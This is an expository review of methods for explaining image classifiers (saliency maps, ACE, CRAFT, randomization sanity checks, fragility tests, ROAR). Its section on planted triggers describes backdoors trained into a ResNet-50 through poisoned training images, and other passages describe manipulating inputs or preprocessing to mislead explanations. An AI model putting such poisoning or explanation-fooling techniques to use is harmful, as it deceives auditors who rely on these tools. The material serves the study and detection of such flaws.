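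The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH image correctly but reached only 75.2% on the GitHub images, where it wrongly identified COVID in 40% of the patients without it. A hospital that saw only the overall figure could easily have missed this gap.

To find the cause of the false alarms, the team used BiLRP, an extension of relevance propagation that explains why a model treats two images as similar. It scores pairs of regions, one from each image. For pairs of COVID X-rays, the high-scoring regions contained text-like annotations. This would explain the false alarms if text also appears on the GitHub X-rays of patients without COVID. Comparing accuracy between the collections required a record of which collection each image came from, but BiLRP did not.

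The evidence on the X-rays consists of a map and a matching pattern of errors. For CLIP, the general-purpose model, Kauffmann and colleagues also edited the images. Their maps had marked a logo in the corner of two garbage truck photographs. When they added a logo to every image in a test with eight classes of truck, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. This modest drop suggests that CLIP used the trucks as well as the logo's text. Two models trained without captions, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, relied on the truck itself. All three models had a different problem with photographs of fish, where the maps marked the people and hardly marked the fish.

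### From a place to a feature

In each of these cases, a person looked at the marked area and described it with a word such as "tag", "padding" or "text". As with the woodpecker's head, the map doesn't show which property of the marked area mattered. Pasting in the whole source tag doesn't show this either, because it adds the tag's colour, texture and shape all at once. Someone would have to change them one at a time to find out which mattered.

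Another approach is to collect image parts that the network represents similarly and see what they have in common. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, which does this without predefined concepts. ACE takes about 50 photographs of a class and divides each one at three scales, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, so that some segments contain only a texture and others a whole object. It enlarges each segment to full size and runs it through the network. It then clusters segments whose values at a hidden layer are close together, discards the outliers, and computes a TCAV score for each cluster, using its segments as examples of the concept.

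In an ImageNet classifier, the most important cluster of image pieces for "basketball" showed players' jerseys, and the ball ranked lower. Ghorbani and colleagues checked 50 training photographs of basketball and found a jersey in 48. The clusters also seem to affect the predictions. Removing the five most important ones made the network misclassify more than 80% of the photographs it had got right. For 20 of the 100 classes studied, the network chose the right class more than 80% of the time when shown only pieces from the top four clusters, scattered at random on a blank image.

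The clusters have no names. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) notes that a person has to go through them and match them to human concepts. Thirty participants found the clusters coherent, correctly picking the odd one out of six images 99% of the time. They agreed less when describing a cluster in one word, with an average of 56% choosing the most common word or a synonym. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". These are different hypotheses about the network, since only the first predicts a response to a person seen from behind. Ghorbani and co-authors describe the labels in their paper's illustrations as their subjective interpretation.

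*CRAFT* (2023) describes a later method that changes most of these steps. ACE puts each piece in exactly one cluster, and filling in the space around an irregular segment can itself affect the network. CRAFT uses rectangular crops and lets each contain several concepts at once. Suppose A is a table with one row per crop, holding the crop's values at a hidden layer, none of them negative. CRAFT looks for two smaller tables, also without negative numbers, such that

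A ≈ U · Wᵀ

Each column of W is a direction in the hidden layer that represents a concept, and each row of U lists how much of each concept a crop contains. If a concept looks like a mix of different things, the method takes the 10% of crops that contain the most of it and repeats the calculation at an earlier layer, which can split the concept into sub-concepts.

To measure importance, CRAFT randomly turns the amounts of the concepts up and down and records the class score Y. The importance of concept i is

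Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all the other concepts fixed)] / Var(Y)

The importance of concept i is the share of the variation in the score that remains, on average, when all the other concepts are held fixed. A concept that the network ignores gets zero. The method can also trace each concept back to the pixels to produce a separate saliency map, so the user sees where the concept appears in the image alongside similar crops from other images.

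The crops don't always form an obvious group. In the tests for *CRAFT*, participants had to pick out the one crop in five that came from a different concept of the same class. Machine learning experts succeeded 70% of the time and other participants 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. For sub-concepts, the rates rose to 75% and 67%. Most people can evidently see that the crops belong together, but they can find the odd one out without agreeing on what the others have in common.

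### Networks with a planted trigger

When a network learns a shortcut on its own, nobody knows in advance what the correct saliency map is. Researchers can get around this by planting a shortcut themselves. One such shortcut is a trojan, a hidden behaviour trained into the network so that a particular trigger in the image produces a particular wrong answer.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, planted several backdoors in a ResNet-50. They tested saliency maps on four whose triggers were small pictures, each 64 by 64 pixels in a 224-by-224 image. A smiley face, for instance, made the network classify an image as a bullfrog. They put a trigger and a false label on only one in every 3,000 training images, but afterwards each trigger caused the planted error on at least 85% of the intended photographs. Overall accuracy fell by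 less than two percentage points.

They then ran 16 attribution methods on 100 images containing triggers. Ten methods used gradients, including the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, and six altered the input and measured the effect. The ideal map was 1 at every trigger pixel and 0 elsewhere. Each method's score was its map's L1 distance from this ideal, the sum of the absolute differences over all pixels.

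Most methods did better than a simple edge detector most of the time, but almost all of them nearly always did worse than a blank, all-zero map. The only method that frequently did better than the blank map was occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records how much the output changes.

Much of the saliency maps' loss to a blank map comes from the way they were scored. The trigger covers about 8% of the image, so a blank map is wrong by 1 on 8% of the pixels and exactly right on the rest, for an average error of 0.082. A map with the ideal value of 1 all over the trigger and a faint 0.1 everywhere else would show a viewer the trigger at once, but its average error is worse, at 0.092. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that a map can be informative without matching the trigger exactly. They add, fairly, that the blank map is a weak baseline, since a map that marked a single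 correct pixel and left the rest at zero would beat it.

In a later version of the paper, Casper and colleagues measured the correlation between each map and the ideal one, which doesn't penalise a faint, even background. They also added a second network, VGG19. Occlusion was again the only method that consistently did well, this time compared with the edge detector. Five other methods beat the edge detector by modest margins on average, but only one of them, the plain gradient, was gradient-based. So the poor result does not depend entirely on the L1 score, although the comparison with a blank map does. They also warn that a planted trigger tends to have an unusually strong effect on the network, which may make it easier to find than a real flaw. Occlusion also has weaknesses, such as missing very small or very large features, or several that act together.

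### Shortcuts that the user does not suspect

Casper's test measures whether a map marks the trigger in a picture that contains it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied a harder case, in which an engineer receives a finished network and does not know what might be wrong with it.

They worked with X-rays of hands, sorted by bone age into five classes, X-rays of knees, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each data set they added one of three signals to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on the signal if adding it to images of other classes switched the prediction to the class trained with the signal more than 85% of the time. Networks that stayed below 10% for all three signals counted as normal.

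The study covered four gradient-based methods. Adebayo and his co-authors compared maps using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives their results for the hospital tag on hand X-rays.

| Maps compared | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
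|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that relies on the tag, tagged X-ray, against the tag's true position | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network, tagged X-ray, against the tag's true position | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| The two networks against each other, X-rays without tags | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the maps mark the tag fairly well when it is in the picture and the network relies on it. The second row shows that they also mark the tag when the network ignores it. The difference between the two cases almost disappears for the dog photographs, where the plain gradient scored 0.71 for the network that relied on the tag and 0.76 for the normal one. A bright tag on a map is therefore poor evidence of a shortcut until someone removes the tag and checks the output.

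The third row represents the engineer who has only clean images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't alert her to the problem. This is clear for guided backpropagation, whose maps look much the same for both networks. Randomization checks expose that weakness more directly. For the other three methods, the scores alone are not enough to support this conclusion. Scores of 0.35 to 0.39 count as weak similarity on the study's scale, so the maps do differ. But maps from two normal networks might differ as much, and without that comparison a low score is hard to interpret. The better argument is that a map can't mark a tag in an image that has none. Even if the engineer noticed something odd, she couldn't tell from the map that hospital tags were to blame.

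The maps failed to reveal blur even when it was present and the researchers knew where to look. Scores for the hand X-rays fell to between 0.13 and 0.21. A map can highlight the background, but blur is a property of the background and has no distinct shape to highlight.

ACE needs no list of concepts, but when Adebayo and his co-authors ran its segmentation step on the altered images, it isolated the tag in only 25% of them and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

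They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only one of the two groups was warned about possible shortcuts. For networks with a shortcut, people who saw only the predictions gave a median rating of 4, with or without the warning. Those who saw SmoothGrad maps gave a median of 3, again in both groups. Only people given both the warning and TCAV scores rejected the faulty network, with a median of 2. The SmoothGrad maps do seem to have made people more cautious about networks with a shortcut, since the normal network still got a 4, but a neutral rating of 3 wouldn't stop a faulty classifier from being used.

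However, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some types of explanation may be effective on shortcuts the user doesn't know about, and proposes a way to compare all types on such shortcuts.

### Would looking at the photographs have been enough?

Casper and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a saliency map can mark a feature only if the feature is in the image, so the analyst must already have images that contain it. They argue that a simple analysis of the data could then serve the same purpose. Someone who looks through all the photographs that a network labels "bullfrog" will soon notice the smiley faces without computing any gradients. They prefer methods that generate the trigger from the network alone. Those methods also need much improvement. Even with the best of them, fewer than half of the participants could pick the right trigger from eight options.

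Some evidence supports the objection. Adebayo and colleagues cite a large user study by Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in which attribution maps helped people no more than similar training images did.

The horse photographs are the best reply to the advice to "simply look at the data". Lapuschkin and colleagues point out that the source tags in PASCAL VOC went unnoticed for almost a decade, even though the photographs were public and many researchers used them. Anyone could have found the tags by looking, but it is harder to search thousands of photographs without knowing what to look for than to check a corner that a map has marked. This isn't a controlled comparison, as most of those researchers were presumably not searching for flaws, but it does show that the advice is harder to follow than it sounds. The aeroplane case is stronger evidence, because the software added the strips of blue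 as it fed the photographs into the network, so browsing the data set would not have revealed them.

A data set also can't show which of its regularities a particular model has learned. The source tags were available to both classifiers, but only one used them.

The experiments for *CRAFT* measured more directly how much maps help people predict a network's output. Participants studied photographs with the network's predictions and an explanation, then predicted its output on new photographs. One task used photographs of huskies and wolves from a data set known for a classifier that told the animals apart by the snow behind them. By the third session, two comparison groups with none of the tested explanations were right 63% and 61% of the time. People with plain gradient maps reached 73%, those with Grad-CAM 84% and those with CRAFT 96%. In a second task, participants predicted whether the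 network would answer red fox or kit fox. No method clearly beat the baseline of about 59%, and people with CRAFT finished at 49%.

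## Faithfulness and the checks a map should pass

Maps helped participants in the husky and wolf experiment predict the network's output, but a map can be useful, or look right, without being faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. They wrote about language processing, but their definitions apply equally well to images. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) defines faithfulness more concretely for saliency maps: a map should mark every region that substantially influences the output, and no other region.

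Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heatmap for text that helps users without being faithful. It marks random content words when the system's answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and so make better decisions, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither users' performance nor their opinion of a map can measure its faithfulness. Human labels for the "right" region can't measure it either, because they record what a model should use rather than what it does use. The husky and wolf experiment is somewhat better evidence, because participants had to predict the network's output even when it was wrong.

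Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation is an approximation, so for some inputs it will differ from what the model does. People who look for a counterexample to a method will probably find one, and proving one method after another "unfaithful" gives little help in choosing between them. The four-pixel score shows how information gets lost. Its Integrated Gradients map is (1.5, 1.5, 1, 0), but the linear score 1.5·x₁ + 1.5·x₂ + x₃ + 2·x₄ has exactly the same map for that image. Blacking out pixel 1 alone lowers the linear score by 1.5 and leaves the capped score unchanged, so a reader can't predict the effect from the map alone. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular group of inputs. That seems the right standard, though they leave the measure itself to future work.

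### Replacing the network

Some checks don't require knowing the correct map. For example, an analyst can compare a trained network's map with one from a network that has learned nothing. If the maps are the same, they can't explain what the trained network learned.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) shows that some saliency maps look strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a classical program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier or training data. A bird's edges lie on the bird, so a viewer who expects the network to use the bird will take even the edge detector's output as confirmation.

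Adebayo and colleagues tested which methods behave like edge detectors by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones and recomputing the maps. In one experiment they randomized the layers one after another, from the class scores down to the pixels, leaving each layer random as they moved to the next. For Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, this took 17 stages, with a new set of maps at each. In another experiment they randomized a single layer at a time and kept the others trained, to see which layers a map depends on.

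A third experiment kept the training procedure the same but shuffled the labels of two sets of small pictures, one of handwritten digits and one of items of clothing. Networks were trained until they got more than 95% of the shuffled training labels right. Such a network can only have memorised the pictures, and it does no better than guessing on new ones. A map that explains how pictures relate to their labels should look different for this network than for one trained on the correct labels.

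They compared maps by eye and with several measures, including the structural similarity index and rank correlation. Rank correlation is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Method | Weights randomized from the top down | Labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
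| Guided backpropagation | No change | Some visible change, but most of the digit still counts as positive evidence |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Signs change, outline remains | Signs change, shape of the digit remains |

Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map to get finer detail. Randomizing single layers gave similar results. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the plain gradient and Grad-CAM pass, and that the methods that failed can't support tasks such as debugging a model.

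A saliency map can show the edges in an image even when the network has learned nothing. One example is a very small network that slides a single random 3-by-3 filter over a greyscale image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The derivative for a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are on. In a uniform area, they are all on or all off, so every pixel has the same derivative. Where the brightness changes, some are on and some are off, so the derivative differs from its surroundings and the edge appears in the map. Adebayo and colleagues suggest, but do not prove, that something similar happens in deeper networks.

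### The bird that stayed visible

Integrated Gradients gave mixed results. In the map of a junco, a small bird, the outline was still recognisable after several blocks of Inception v3 had random weights. The rank correlation of the absolute values also stayed high, but the correlation of the signed values fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

Integrated gradients multiplies the gradients by xᵢ − xᵢ′, the difference between the image and the baseline. Randomizing the network scrambles the gradients but leaves this factor unchanged. With a black baseline, dark pixels get values near zero and bright ones get large values of random sign, so a display of absolute values partly reproduces the photograph. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed this without a network by multiplying ImageNet photographs by two unrelated arrays of random numbers. The two products still resembled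 each other.

An earlier version of their study, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), used only absolute values. In a note on that paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) defended Integrated Gradients, which they had helped to invent. They pointed out that nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical handwritten-digit image are black. With a black baseline, these pixels score zero for any network, trained or not, and the shared zeros alone push the rank correlation between the trained and untrained networks' maps towards 1. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4. Two maps made by multiplying the digit by random numbers correlate at 0.424, so 0.4 is roughly what an untrained network should give.

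The defence is convincing about the numerical values. Those for a randomized network add up to nearly zero, but rescaling each map to full brightness hides this warning sign. Sundararajan and Taly agree that people look at the pictures and not the numbers, and that the visualisations need more work. An analyst who looks only at absolute values could still mistake a randomized network's map for a trained network's.

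### Does the choice of task decide the result?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the tasks in these experiments could make a good method fail. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit, so trained and untrained networks both respond to it. The correct maps for the two networks may then be nearly the same, and their similarity is not evidence against the method. ImageNet photographs may have the same problem because they often have one centred object.

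They express this as a causal graph. The choice of network and the choice of image both affect the map, and the task affects both choices, because it determines what the network learns and which images it gets. The task is therefore a confounder, a common cause that can distort the apparent effect of one thing on another. Their remedy is to average over tasks:

effect for image x = Σₜ P(t | x) · [map of x for a network trained on task t − map of x for an untrained network]

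The checks should include artificial tasks for which the correct map is known. In one, half of the digits lack their bottom half, and the network has to identify which ones. In another, a digit may appear with a rectangle or a circle, and one network learns to classify the digit while a second learns to classify the added shape. For a third, Yona and Greenfeld put two small ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only the espresso determines the label. Guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and untrained networks in all three tasks. In the tasks with two objects, both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient marked the relevant one.

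The argument may not need the causal vocabulary. Adebayo and colleagues always compared two maps of the same image, so the choice of image could not have distorted the comparison. But training changes a map more on some tasks than on others, and they measured the change on tasks where it may be small. These points are enough to refute the strong claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the network. They don't make the method informative about an ordinary photograph, for which a trained and an untrained network produce nearly the same map. Yona and Greenfeld are more sceptical and conclude that if both methods pass a carefully designed check, the check may be too weak to distinguish between them.

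### Noise gets a good score

A second objection concerns the use of the check to rank methods. Many researchers took the view that the less a map resembles its randomized version, the better the method. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that pure noise does extremely well by this standard. The structural similarity index of two maps A and B contains the factor

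(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps in a small patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and so, nearly, is the index. The gradients of ReLU networks statistically resemble noise, so part of the plain gradient's good result may come from its speckle.

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map shouldn't change completely when only the top layers are random. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, the layers above can't either, whatever their weights. So if the lower layers ignore a uniform lake surface, a faithful map has to leave it dark both before and after randomization. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay dominant. Suppose a unit has two equally large groups of inputs, all with random weights, and the values in one group are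 at least ten times those in the other. By a theorem in the paper, when the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's total exceeds it at most about 3% of the time. Consistent with this, *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) reports that object shapes disappear from its maps before edges do as randomization proceeds downwards.

Some networks have skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of such a network, ResNet-34, its 1,000 class scores stayed closely correlated with the original scores. The maps from layer-wise relevance propagation also hardly changed, which was correct because the network was still computing much the same thing.

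Their most striking evidence comes from an occlusion test, which covers or alters the highest-scoring regions and measures how far the prediction falls. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. So the method with the worst randomization score identified regions that mattered more to the prediction than the regions those three methods identified. Several of the researchers had a stake in the result because they had invented relevance propagation, which also scores poorly under randomization, but the occlusion test is still a fair challenge to the randomization check.

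The occlusion test does not fully vindicate the maps, however, because it replaced each region with a blurred copy, and blurring changes an image most at its edges. A map that marks the edges of the main object could score well without reflecting anything the network had learned, so an edge detector would have been a good control. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the results of occlusion tests depend on how the image is altered. They accept that a map should depend on the network's weights, but recommend using the similarity score only to check whether it depends on them at all.

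### Later versions of the check

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) made two changes to deal with these problems. One version randomizes from the bottom layer up, so that no trained lower layers remain, and averages the maps of 50 noisy copies of each image before comparing them. The averaging removes much of the speckle, which made the plain gradient and SmoothGrad do worse. On VGG-16, the largest gap between methods shrank from 0.38 to 0.34.

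The other version drops the similarity comparison. It randomizes all the layers and calculates how much more disordered the map becomes:

score = (entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

The entropy is computed from a histogram of the map's values and is highest when the values are spread evenly over the range. Guided backpropagation ranks above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad in this version, the reverse of the 2018 result. Random maps also score lower than they did in the original check, although Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad still scored slightly below random in some settings. Every method's maps changed to some degree, so all the methods pass if a map only has to depend on the weights. Hedström and colleagues rated the reliability of the original check and their two versions on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the average scores were between 0.52 and 0.74.

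Researchers still run the check, with more safeguards. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out the structural similarity index because of Binder's results. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomizes only the last three layers of VGG-16 and treats the outcome as a complementary diagnostic. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for weather models, randomizes all the weights with five random seeds and also compares each map with the input, a comparison that would have revealed the cause of the junco's outline.

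Whether a map passes can still depend on how similarity is measured. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a map from a small medical-image model was compared with the map produced after all the model's weights were randomized. Their cosine similarity was 0.963, where 1 means the same pattern, so by that measure the map hardly depends on the weights. But the top tenth of patches in the two maps overlapped by only 10.9%, close to the 10% expected by chance. Smooth maps without negative values nearly always have a high cosine similarity, regardless of which regions they highlight. According to *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), the way the random weights are drawn may also matter, although Adebayo and colleagues got identical results with two distributions.

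### Shifting the input

Conversely, the map should stay the same if the network's behaviour does not change. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues tested this in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) by adding a constant to every pixel value, a change programmers make routinely.

A unit in the first layer computes w·x + b, where the w are weights and b is a constant called the bias. If every image x becomes x + m, a second network with the bias b − w·m gives exactly the same result:

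w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b

Adding a constant to every input pixel and adjusting the first layer's biases to cancel it leaves all later layers, class scores and derivatives unchanged. Kindermans and colleagues did this with a digit classifier, coding black as −1 and white as 0 instead of black as 0 and white as 1. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation gave the same maps for the original and adjusted networks, but gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline gave different ones.

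In the four-pixel example, the new coding changes the image from (1, 1, 1, 0) to (0, 0, 0, −1). The gradient is still (0, 0, 1, 2), but gradient times input changes from (0, 0, 1, 0) to (0, 0, 0, −2). This is also the Integrated Gradients map with a white baseline, because zero now stands for white. The new coding has therefore changed the baseline from black to white. Such a change can easily happen by accident, because many programs subtract an average colour before classifying a photograph.

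Integrated Gradients passed when the baseline was the darkest value in each coding. Kindermans and colleagues then made it fail with this baseline too, by adding a pattern to the images instead of a constant. When the pattern was a faint drawing of a cat and the biases were suitably adjusted, the network still recognised the digit, but the maps from several methods showed a cat. For Integrated Gradients, the remedy is fairly simple. If the user adds the same pattern to the baseline, it cancels in the difference between image and baseline, and the map is exactly what it was before. However, the user has to know what the preprocessing did, which someone trying to deceive her won't disclose.

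### Unstable maps and unstable networks

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017), Ghorbani, Abid and Zou searched for changes to an image that were too small to see and would alter the saliency map but not the network's label. They used 512 photographs that a small ImageNet classifier had labelled correctly, and changed no pixel value by more than 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. In one case they moved the bright area of the map from a trailer truck to a cloud above it, and the network still answered "trailer truck".

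Even random noise of this size left fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels in the top 1,000 for the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and a third method. Chance would give about 2%. The overall shape of the maps changed little, so the noise is mainly a problem for interpreting individual pixels. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three to manipulate.

Second derivatives explain how a small change δ to the image affects the gradient. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of the class score, the gradient changes by about H·δ. A linear score has H = 0, so its gradient doesn't change. For a score of the form g(w·x), the gradient changes in proportion to w·δ. An attacker can match the sign of each pixel's change to the sign of its weight, so that the effects add up. With 150,000 weights of equal size, the total is about 390 times the typical effect of random changes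 of the same size. In this simple formula all the derivatives grow or shrink together, so the ranking of pixels stays the same, but in a network with many units they can change by different factors.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe a common assumption that a network reasons similarly about similar inputs when it gives them similar outputs. Under this assumption, a method that explains those inputs differently is unfaithful. Ghorbani and colleagues disagree that their own examples show unfaithful maps. They write that the gradient correctly measures how the network responds at one exact image, both before and after the image is changed, and they attribute the fragility to the network.

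The four-pixel score supports both views. For the image (0.5, 0.49, 1, 0), the gradient is (3, 3, 1, 2). Brightening the second pixel to 0.51 takes the first two pixels past the cap, which changes the gradient to (0, 0, 1, 2) but raises the score only from 3.97 to 4. Both gradients are exact. The second map is faithful to what a tiny change would do, but it is badly wrong as an account of what produced the score, because the first two pixels still contribute about three points. Integrated Gradients barely changes, from (1.5, 1.47, 1, 0) to about (1.49, 1.51, 1, 0). Stability therefore depends on the combination of network and method, a point that *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) makes in its title.

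Smoothing the map is one response, but it can make the map less faithful to the network. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, observe that ReLU networks have sharp transitions and sometimes rely on single pixels. A method that produces smooth maps therefore in effect explains a smoother substitute for the network, and they measure the gap between the two. Another option is to change how the network is trained. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports that adversarial training, which exposes a network to deliberately misleading images, gives sharper maps that can still be unstable, and that smoothing the network's internal feature maps during training restores much of the stability. This option is open to someone building a classifier, but not to an auditor who has to explain an existing one.

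### What a result allows us to conclude

A map that stays the same when the weights are randomized is not evidence of what the network learned in training, at least for images like those in the check. It may still contain information about the photograph or the network's architecture. The failure doesn't necessarily carry over to other tasks, as the espresso and baboon pictures show. If a map changes under a constant shift, the baseline is the first thing to check. If it changes under faint noise, it can't support a ranking of single pixels, though it may still support a claim about a whole region.

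Passing these checks shows much less than failing them. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) points out that a fixed random pattern, used as the map for every image and every network, is perfectly stable. Randomizing the weights would expose that pattern because it wouldn't change, but a slightly more complex method would pass. Suppose a method seeds a random number generator with all of a network's weights except the biases, and outputs the resulting noise as the map for every image. New weights or shuffled labels produce a completely different map. The map stays the same under a constant shift, because only the biases differ, and under any change to the image. It therefore passes every check described here without showing which pixels matter. Sarpong and Commey accordingly call the randomization checks necessary but not sufficient.

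An analyst can compute the same map of the carton photograph for a network with random weights. The watermark may well stand out there too, because printed characters have many sharp edges. If it does, its brightness is no evidence that training made it stand out. If it stands out only in the trained network's map, she can rule out the edges alone as the explanation, but she still has to test whether the carton score depends on the watermark.

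## Whether a large gradient marks a pixel the network relies on

People who read a plain gradient map tend to assume that pixels with larger derivatives matter more to the prediction. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) stated this assumption explicitly and tested it. They were responding to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, in which Leavitt and Morcos (2020) called for hypotheses about such methods that an experiment could refute.

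The plain gradient passes the randomization checks, so its maps depend on what the network has learned, but they could still rank the pixels wrongly. For the four-pixel score, the gradient ranks the black pixel first and the pair that supplies most of the score last. That score is invented, so it shows that the assumption can fail but not how often it fails in trained networks.

Shah and his co-authors state the assumption in two ways. In one version, large derivatives mark the pixels that matter to the network's prediction. In the other, they mark discriminative features, the parts of an image that carry information about the correct label. These can differ, since a cardboard box carries information about the label "carton" even if the network uses only the watermark.

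### Removing pixels and training again

If a map ranks pixels well, removing the top ones should greatly reduce the network's accuracy. But accuracy may also fall because the network never saw images full of blanked pixels in training. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with a constant value, the accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs blanked in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore occurred because the original network had not been trained on such images, and a random tenth of the pixels was enough for fairly good classification.

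Their method, ROAR (for "remove and retrain"), builds on this:

1. Train a network and compute a map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

A better ranking should make accuracy fall further. Hooker and colleagues applied ROAR to ImageNet and collections of food and bird photographs, training five networks for each setting. They included two controls that don't use the network, a random ranking and an edge detector. The table shows the results for ImageNet with 90% of the pixels removed.

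| Ranking | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.53% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% |
| Plain gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad, squaring each gradient before averaging | 11.09% |
| VarGrad, the variance of the gradient over noisy copies | 10.41% |

The three basic methods did worse than a random ranking, and the pattern was similar for food and birds. However, the plain gradient was at a disadvantage because Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by the signed derivative, which put pixels with strongly negative derivatives last. Most saliency maps use the absolute value. When the team squared the derivatives, which gives the same order as taking absolute values, all three basic methods did only slightly better than random, even though they have access to the whole network.

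The large advantage of the last two methods is harder to interpret. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these methods removed whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered over the photograph, but they left the reason to future work. Part of the reason is probably that neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a new network can often make up for an isolated missing pixel but not for a missing object. The positions of the blanked pixels may also reveal the class, because they come from a network that was given the original picture. Random blanking gives no such clue, which could explain how a ranking can do worse than chance.

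### Comparing the top with the bottom

Shah and colleagues point out that the assumption compares high-ranked pixels with low-ranked ones, so a test should do the same. Their measure, DiffROAR, is

DiffROAR(k) = accuracy when only the top k% of pixels remain − accuracy when only the bottom k% remain

Each accuracy comes from a new network trained on images in which all the other pixels are black. A positive value supports the assumption that a large gradient marks a pixel the network relies on. A negative value means the pixels with the smallest derivatives are more useful for classification. A random ranking gives zero on average.

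They ranked pixels by absolute value, varied k from 5% to 100%, and compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which had learned to withstand small image changes designed to mislead them. They used small fully connected networks for the two simpler data sets.

| Data set | Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | Two hidden layers | Positive for every k below 100% | Positive, and roughly 10 to 30 points higher at k = 10% |
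| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | Two hidden layers | No better than random for most k | Positive |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | ResNet-50 | Negative for k below 40% | Positive |
| ImageNet-10 (ImageNet photographs in ten broad groups) | ResNet-18 | Negative for k below 40% | Positive |

For both sets of photographs, a new network learned more from the pixels with the smallest derivatives than from those with the largest. Shah and colleagues call this a gross violation of the assumption. That description fits the ResNets better than some other designs. At k = 20%, DiffROAR was about −5 points for DenseNet-121, but 2 for Inception v3 and 1 for VGG-11, so the ranking was nearly uninformative for the last two rather than reversed. Adversarial training raised all three to roughly 15 points. The CIFAR-10 results hardly changed when the team filled the blanked pixels with noise instead of black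 or varied the retraining settings.

### The retrained network is a different network

All these accuracies were measured on networks other than the one that produced the maps. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If it doesn't drop, either the pixels were uninformative or other pixels contain the same information. Shah and colleagues cite evidence that networks with the same architecture tend to learn similar features, though they call this assumption the major limitation of both methods.

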